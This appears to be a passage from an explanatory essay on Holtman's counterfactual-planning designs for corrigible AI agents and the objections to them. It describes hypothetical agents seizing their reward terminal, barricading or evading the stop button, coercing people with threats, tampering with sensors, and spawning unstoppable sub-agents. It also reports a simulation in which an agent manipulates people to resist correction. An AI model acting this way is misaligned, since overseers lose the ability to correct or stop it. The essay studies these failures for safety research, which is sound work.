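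Holtman had trouble seeing what kind of circularity Leong meant. He replied that a mathematical system, a physical theory or a whole theory of knowledge may rest on points it does not justify. He thinks this is good, provided the points are clearly identified.

Leong is right that Holtman's construction is circular. An entry in S for an action nobody takes describes what would happen if someone took it. Holtman can explain the entry by describing an experiment that would measure it, but that explanation is counterfactual too. The circularity doesn't affect the arithmetic, since the courier can average travel times without a theory of counterfactuals. It matters more when there are two edits to choose between, as with Newcomb's predictor. Leong asks how to determine which other things should change along with the decision. Stated axioms can specify an answer, but they don't show that it is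 a good one.

The winning entry, *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, by the forum user tailcalled, looks for support outside the circle by arguing that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the causal structure of the world affects which of them succeed. Selecting for certain consequences therefore favors agents that reason causally. This resembles random exploration on a very large scale, and it would explain why Holtman's kind of counterfactual is so useful. But selection favors whatever helps creatures succeed, and among creatures that often met Newcomb's predictor, it would favor those that take one box.

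### Predictions for situations that never occur

Even without predictors or copies, nobody can fully check that L is close to S, because exhaustive testing is impossible in a complex environment, as Holtman acknowledges. An environment with 100 on-off features and ten possible actions has more than 10³¹ combinations of state and action. Holtman suggests that proving that the learning system follows some further principle, such as the laws of probability, could increase confidence that L is close to S for the untested combinations.

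Some of Holtman's planning worlds depend on such combinations by design. One is the planning world of an oracle, an AI system that answers questions about the future. An oracle that gives whichever answer is most likely to come true may produce self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, its forecast of a bank run may start the run. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. Their system occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it and learns from those occasions.

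Holtman's version moves the erasures into the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. The oracle predicts what will happen in that world two time steps later, then displays its answer to people in the real world. L must therefore predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, although the real oracle never shows them one.

Holtman offers two remedies. The designers can blank the real screen at random moments, as Armstrong and O'Rorke do, and accept that users lose some answers. Or the system can learn from occasions when people asked about something else and received an answer irrelevant to the present question. The second remedy avoids this loss, but it assumes that people who receive an irrelevant answer behave like people who receive none. That may be false if people who see a blank screen consult a second oracle. The first oracle's forecast would then describe a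 world in which everyone has read the second oracle's answer.

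## What planning in a deliberately inaccurate world achieves

The oracle with the blank screen plans in a world that its designers know is inaccurate. Holtman uses the same method on agents that do more than answer questions, mainly to deal with the risk that their designers have given them the wrong goal. In one example, the owners of an agent want it to maximize human happiness but can't turn happiness into a formula, so they start with a reward function that counts smiling people. The agent finds the loophole of putting people on drugs that make them smile. The owners then want a new function that ignores anyone on such drugs.

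A capable planner may try to stop people from giving it a new objective function, because a future in which it pursues the new function scores badly under the old one. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it does not resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. The word, which Robert Miles suggested, entered the technical literature in 2015. Some writers have since also used it for agents that actively help people work out what they want, but Holtman's designs aim only to prevent resistance.

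### Ten paperclips or a new reward function

Suppose the owners of a paperclip-making agent can correct it through an input terminal, which sends the current reward function to the agent's compute core. Holtman splits the state of the environment into the terminal's signal, I, and everything else, X, which includes the atoms of the terminal itself. The reward at each step is

Rₜ = iₜ(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

At each step, the core reads the function the terminal is sending and applies it to what happens in the rest of the world. The first function counts new paperclips.

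The agent can either make 10 paperclips and leave the terminal alone, or type in a new function that always returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The table compares these two actions for a factual planner and for the counterfactual planner that Holtman puts in its place.

| Action | Reward now | Next reward, factual planner | Next reward, counterfactual planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
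| Enter the new function | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | same as for making paperclips |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the factual planner can earn a discounted reward of at most 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 from making paperclips over the two steps, so it takes over the terminal instead. It would also fight anyone who stood in the way, because even a 1% chance of winning gives an expected reward of 10⁹⁹⁹⁸ before discounting.

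Holtman builds the counterfactual planner by editing the planning world. He reroutes most of the arrows that leave the later signals I₁, I₂ and so on, so that they leave I₀, the signal at the moment of planning. He also deletes the arrows from the signals to the actions. Today's function now scores every future step in the planning world, whatever anyone types into the terminal later. Entering the new function would mean 10 fewer paperclips with no benefit in return, so the agent makes paperclips.

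The owners can still correct the real agent. When they enter a new function, the core reads it at the next step and builds a planning world in which that function is I₀. The agent then pursues the new goal as single-mindedly as it did the old one. It had no reason to prevent the change, because in its planning world the change would have made no difference.

### Indifference and its side effects

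Holtman's general term for this is indifference. An agent is indifferent to a node in its planning world if replacing the function that sets the node with any other function leaves the planning world's expected utility unchanged. Often the diagram alone is enough to establish indifference. An agent is indifferent to a node that its actions can affect if no chain of arrows leads from a decision, through that node, to a reward. After the rerouting, no such chain runs through the terminal's later signals.

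Deleting arrows can always create indifference, but deleting every reward would make the agent indifferent to everything and therefore useless. The difficulty is cutting the unwanted chains while keeping the agent able to do its job.

An agent that is indifferent to the terminal's signal also has no reason to look after the terminal. The terminal's atoms are still part of X, and the agent could turn them into paperclips. Holtman's remedy is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep a more accessible supply of scrap metal and spare parts nearby.

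A stranger side effect comes from the people in the planning world, who are the learning system's models of real people. Their terminal doesn't work, and in simulations from Holtman's earlier work this leads them to physically attack the agent, which has complicated effects on what the agent does in the real world. Holtman considers protecting people by giving the humans in the planning world powerful weapons, which should make an agent less willing to start a fight. He warns that this could instead make the real agent more dangerous if it is the agent with the terminal. The reason may be that the agent would prepare for an attack that only the imaginary people have a motive to launch.

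### A stop button with no effect in the plan

Holtman's other main design has an emergency stop button. Its learning world contains an extra variable, the operating mode, which is either "go" or "stop". Once the mode is "stop", the core sends only null commands from then on. The planning world has no such variable, so when someone presses the button there, the agent's model registers the press but the imaginary agent keeps working.

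In one example, a factory makes 10 paperclips per step over 100 steps, without discounting. Someone will press the button after step 20. The agent could prevent this by spending its first five steps barricading the button.

- If the agent plans with an accurate model, leaving the button alone yields 200 paperclips and barricading it yields 950, so it builds the barricade.
- If it plans as Holtman proposes, leaving the button alone yields 1,000 and barricading it still yields 950, so it leaves the button alone.

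The agent therefore has no *direct* incentive to protect itself from the button, meaning one that comes from the button's own effect on reward. It may still have an indirect incentive, through other things such as how people react. In Holtman's example of coercion, the agent considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips, and an accurate model of human psychology predicts that the threat will work better if they can't reach the button. In the factory example, if the barricade makes the threat succeed and the frightened workers add only 60 paperclips, barricading yields 1,010, so the agent chooses it.

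Holtman advises overseers to watch for this move and press the button first. If they always press it in time in the planning world too, the agent has no incentive to make the move. He also adds two automatic interlocks. One stops the agent after a fixed number of steps, in case its overseers can no longer act. The other stops it when the expected utility of its planning world exceeds a set limit. Holtman treats this expected utility as a measure of power, following Bertrand Russell's definition of power as the ability to achieve intended effects. A coercion plan that is nearly certain to succeed may raise the expected utility above the limit and so stop the agent before it takes the first step. A plan less likely to succeed might stay under the limit, in which case Holtman says the agent has become unsafe.

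The power limit also offers some protection against sub-agents, which are other AI systems that the agent builds. An agent with an accurate model might build one so that the work continues after someone presses the stop button. Holtman's agent has no such motive, since it plans as if it will keep working anyway. But it might still build one because two factories make more paperclips than one, and it would have no reason to give that sub-agent a stop button. If the combined power of the two crosses the limit only after the sub-agent is running, the interlock stops the main agent but leaves the sub-agent running. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping sub-agents unsolved.

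### Finding the button inside a learned model

A commenter on the forum post about this design asked how anyone would find the part of a learned model that represents "I get turned off". Deleting that part might work if you knew where it was. But the system could work the idea out again, or it could represent the idea in four unconnected ways, and you would need to find them all.

Holtman replied that he doesn't need to find it. Programmers draw the large-scale structure of the planning world by hand, including the core that ignores the button. The learning system supplies only L, which predicts how the environment responds to actions. L can be an opaque neural network, and it can predict whether someone is about to press the button. The commenter then asked how this differs from building an off switch and not telling the agent about it. Holtman answered that a curious agent would eventually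 discover a secret switch, and safety would then depend on whether the agent started to care about it. His agent can know all about the button, because the fact that the button stops the real core plays no part in its planning.

This is a good answer as long as L describes only the environment. If L also models the real core, it brings the fact that the designers left out back into the planning world. In Holtman's example, a faulty L gives equal weight to two predictions, one of what follows from the action the planner is considering and one of what follows from the action the real core would send. In the factory, the real core does nothing after step 20, so the planner expects about half the usual output from then on. Leaving the button alone is now worth 200 + 400 = 600 paperclips, and a successful barricade looks attractive again.

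Ordinary errors about the environment can have the same effect. An agent that wrongly believes the button sets off explosives in its factory will want to protect the button. Holtman points out that an agent with a perfect L has no direct incentive, and recommends starting the agent with an L that is already good.

Even a perfect L gives no protection if the button cuts the power to the robot's motors instead of signaling the core. Holtman's edit removes only the button's effects inside the core, and the motors are part of the environment. An accurate L therefore predicts that no command will move them after a press, which gives the planner a direct incentive to keep people away from the button. Engineers often want an emergency stop that doesn't rely on the software it is meant to stop, and the method doesn't remove the incentive to prevent its use unless the designers also edit L.

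### Is the agent still coherent?

Yudkowsky has a more general objection. Many AI safety researchers expect capable agents to make coherent choices, roughly meaning choices that consistently pursue some goal, so that nobody can exploit the agent through its own preferences. An agent with almost any goal does better if it keeps running. In a forum exchange, Yudkowsky asked Holtman which rule of coherence his agent breaks and how it behaves as a result.

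Holtman says that the agent gives up an accurate model of its own compute core. The agent is coherent inside its planning world, but it takes the same action in the real world, where the action will sometimes make no sense. He considers this a narrow kind of incoherence, far less dangerous than believing that 2 + 2 = 5.

Yudkowsky had already described how earlier proposals of this type failed. An agent that in effect gives zero probability to anyone pressing its button will tend to remove the button, which it treats as useless, when it redesigns itself. Holtman accepts that his agent is indifferent to the fate of its button, and in his papers he looks for ways to suppress the consequences. The error can also waste money, because the agent will pay today for wire that arrives next week even if someone is certain to stop the factory tomorrow.

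Developers have to train an agent while it is too weak to do harm, and Yudkowsky's deeper worry is that a much smarter version would start to act as if it knew the truth, much as a system trained to think that 2 + 2 = 5 would eventually act as if the answer were 4. Whether this happens seems to depend on how the agent is built. In Holtman's specification, nothing corrects the false part of the model, because the learning system only predicts the environment and the planner never checks its plans against the real core. The worry is much more serious if developers instead train a whole system on the rewards it actually collects, because every paperclip lost to the false belief then counts against that belief.

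Holtman also argues that the agent can count as rational in the real world. The agent always follows its policy, so it always gets the maximum reward from a function that gives 1 when its action is the one its policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The same is true of any agent, and Holtman acknowledges that the construction makes any behavior economically rational. It shows that "rational" has no content until someone says which goals count, so nobody can infer from rationality alone that an agent will resist its stop button. It doesn't answer someone who judges the agent by how many paperclips it makes and sees it buying wire for a factory that is about to close.

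Holtman argues against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must come to treat its interlocks as obstacles. Only the agent in the planning world has the paperclip reward function, and that agent has no interlocks. No part of the real core searches for ways to make more paperclips in the real world by disabling the button.

### Guarding the core

All of this assumes that the core keeps running the program its designers wrote. Holtman shows how an agent could damage the core. Suppose a sensor counts finished paperclips and sends the count to the core's input registers, where the reward function reads it. The agent can raise the count by making paperclips, tampering with the sensor, or changing the registers directly. Changing the registers could damage the interlock software nearby, even if the agent has no incentive to disable the interlocks.

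One countermeasure is to cap the reward at, for example, 5,000 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, no plan can then be worth more than 50,000. Holtman also surrounds the sensor and the core with burglar alarms and subtracts a large penalty if one goes off. If the penalty is 10 million, or 200 times that limit, even a tampering plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms has an expected penalty of 100,000, twice the most it could gain. With a much larger penalty, the agent may divert resources to defending the alarmed zones, possibly at the expense of bystanders.

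One of Holtman's countermeasures relies on the planning world being inaccurate. He adds a "honeypot", a button in a less heavily penalized zone that gives a larger reward than any tampering with the core could. An agent that finds an easy way past the alarms should therefore go to the button first. In the real world, pressing it triggers an interlock that stops the agent. The planning world has no interlocks, so the agent expects to collect the reward and keep working, and has no reason to disable the interlock beforehand.

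Holtman acknowledges that these defenses all depend on L. The alarms and penalties deter the agent only if it predicts them correctly. He concludes that no technique can eliminate the risk and recommends several overlapping safeguards.

### Evidence from toy worlds

The 2021 paper makes its case with diagrams and refers readers to earlier papers for simulations. Those papers add a balancing term to the reward function, following a method of Stuart Armstrong's, to define an agent whose core behaves exactly like the core of the counterfactual planner with the terminal. They also include mathematical proofs of some safety properties. In one set of simulations, a very basic agent manipulates simulated people to slow their updates to its reward function, which shows that resistance to correction doesn't require advanced AI. But a toy world contains only the reactions its programmer wrote into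 it, so it is a poor guide to how often indirect incentives would arise among real people.

The proofs also cover less than some readers assumed. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that in the abstract of his 2019 paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman seemed to promise a safety layer that would work on arbitrarily advanced agents, when he could only show that an agent has certain formal properties. Holtman replied that he meant only formal properties under stated conditions, and that nobody can guarantee perfect safety. Turner also asked how an agent would tell a person pressing the stop button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent doesn't try to tell them apart and stops at any press. He accepts the occasional needless stop because he doesn't trust a learned system to make the distinction in an emergency.

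The work has had a modest following. Holtman later wrote that it was fun to see people call it "Holtman's neglected result". He added that he couldn't fully blame them for neglecting a paper so full of dense mathematics.

### Systems that nobody drew a diagram for

Holtman's designs suit model-based agents, which have a separate model of the environment and a separate planner. In today's language-model agents, a single trained network writes plans and commands as text. That network contains no hand-drawn planning world in which a designer could reroute an arrow.

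It is easy to give such an agent a stop button, since an outside program can stop running the network. Holtman considers his interlocks very easy to add to systems without a separate model. For other designs, he says, one could in theory train a network on the trivial reward function, which rewards it whenever it does what a counterfactual planner would do, but the training might take impractically long.

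In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Holtman mentioned another way to make a system corrigible, which is to train it in a simulation where the button has no effect, then switch off further learning before release. He thinks many existing AI systems are corrigible because of something like this. It is harder to do with a language model, because the model has already learned from a great deal of text about off switches before anyone trains it to act. A language model also lacks the separation, designed into Holtman's agent, between what the system has learned and how it plans.

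A network can nevertheless develop parts that resemble a planner and a model. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) partially reverse-engineered a network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. They found that the network stores its future moves in particular channels of its internal state. High activity at a location in one of these channels means that the network will push a box there in that channel's direction. The connections between channels encode how each action changes a position, so they form part of a learned model of the game. The network builds its plans outward from the boxes and the goals.

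In principle, engineers could edit connections like these to make the network plan with a false rule, which would be a crude version of Holtman's method. But they would first have to find every relevant connection. Holtman avoided this search by drawing the planning world himself. In Sokoban, the researchers knew the rules and could look for them in the network. It would probably be much harder to locate what a language model has learned about being switched off, which may well be stored in more than one place.
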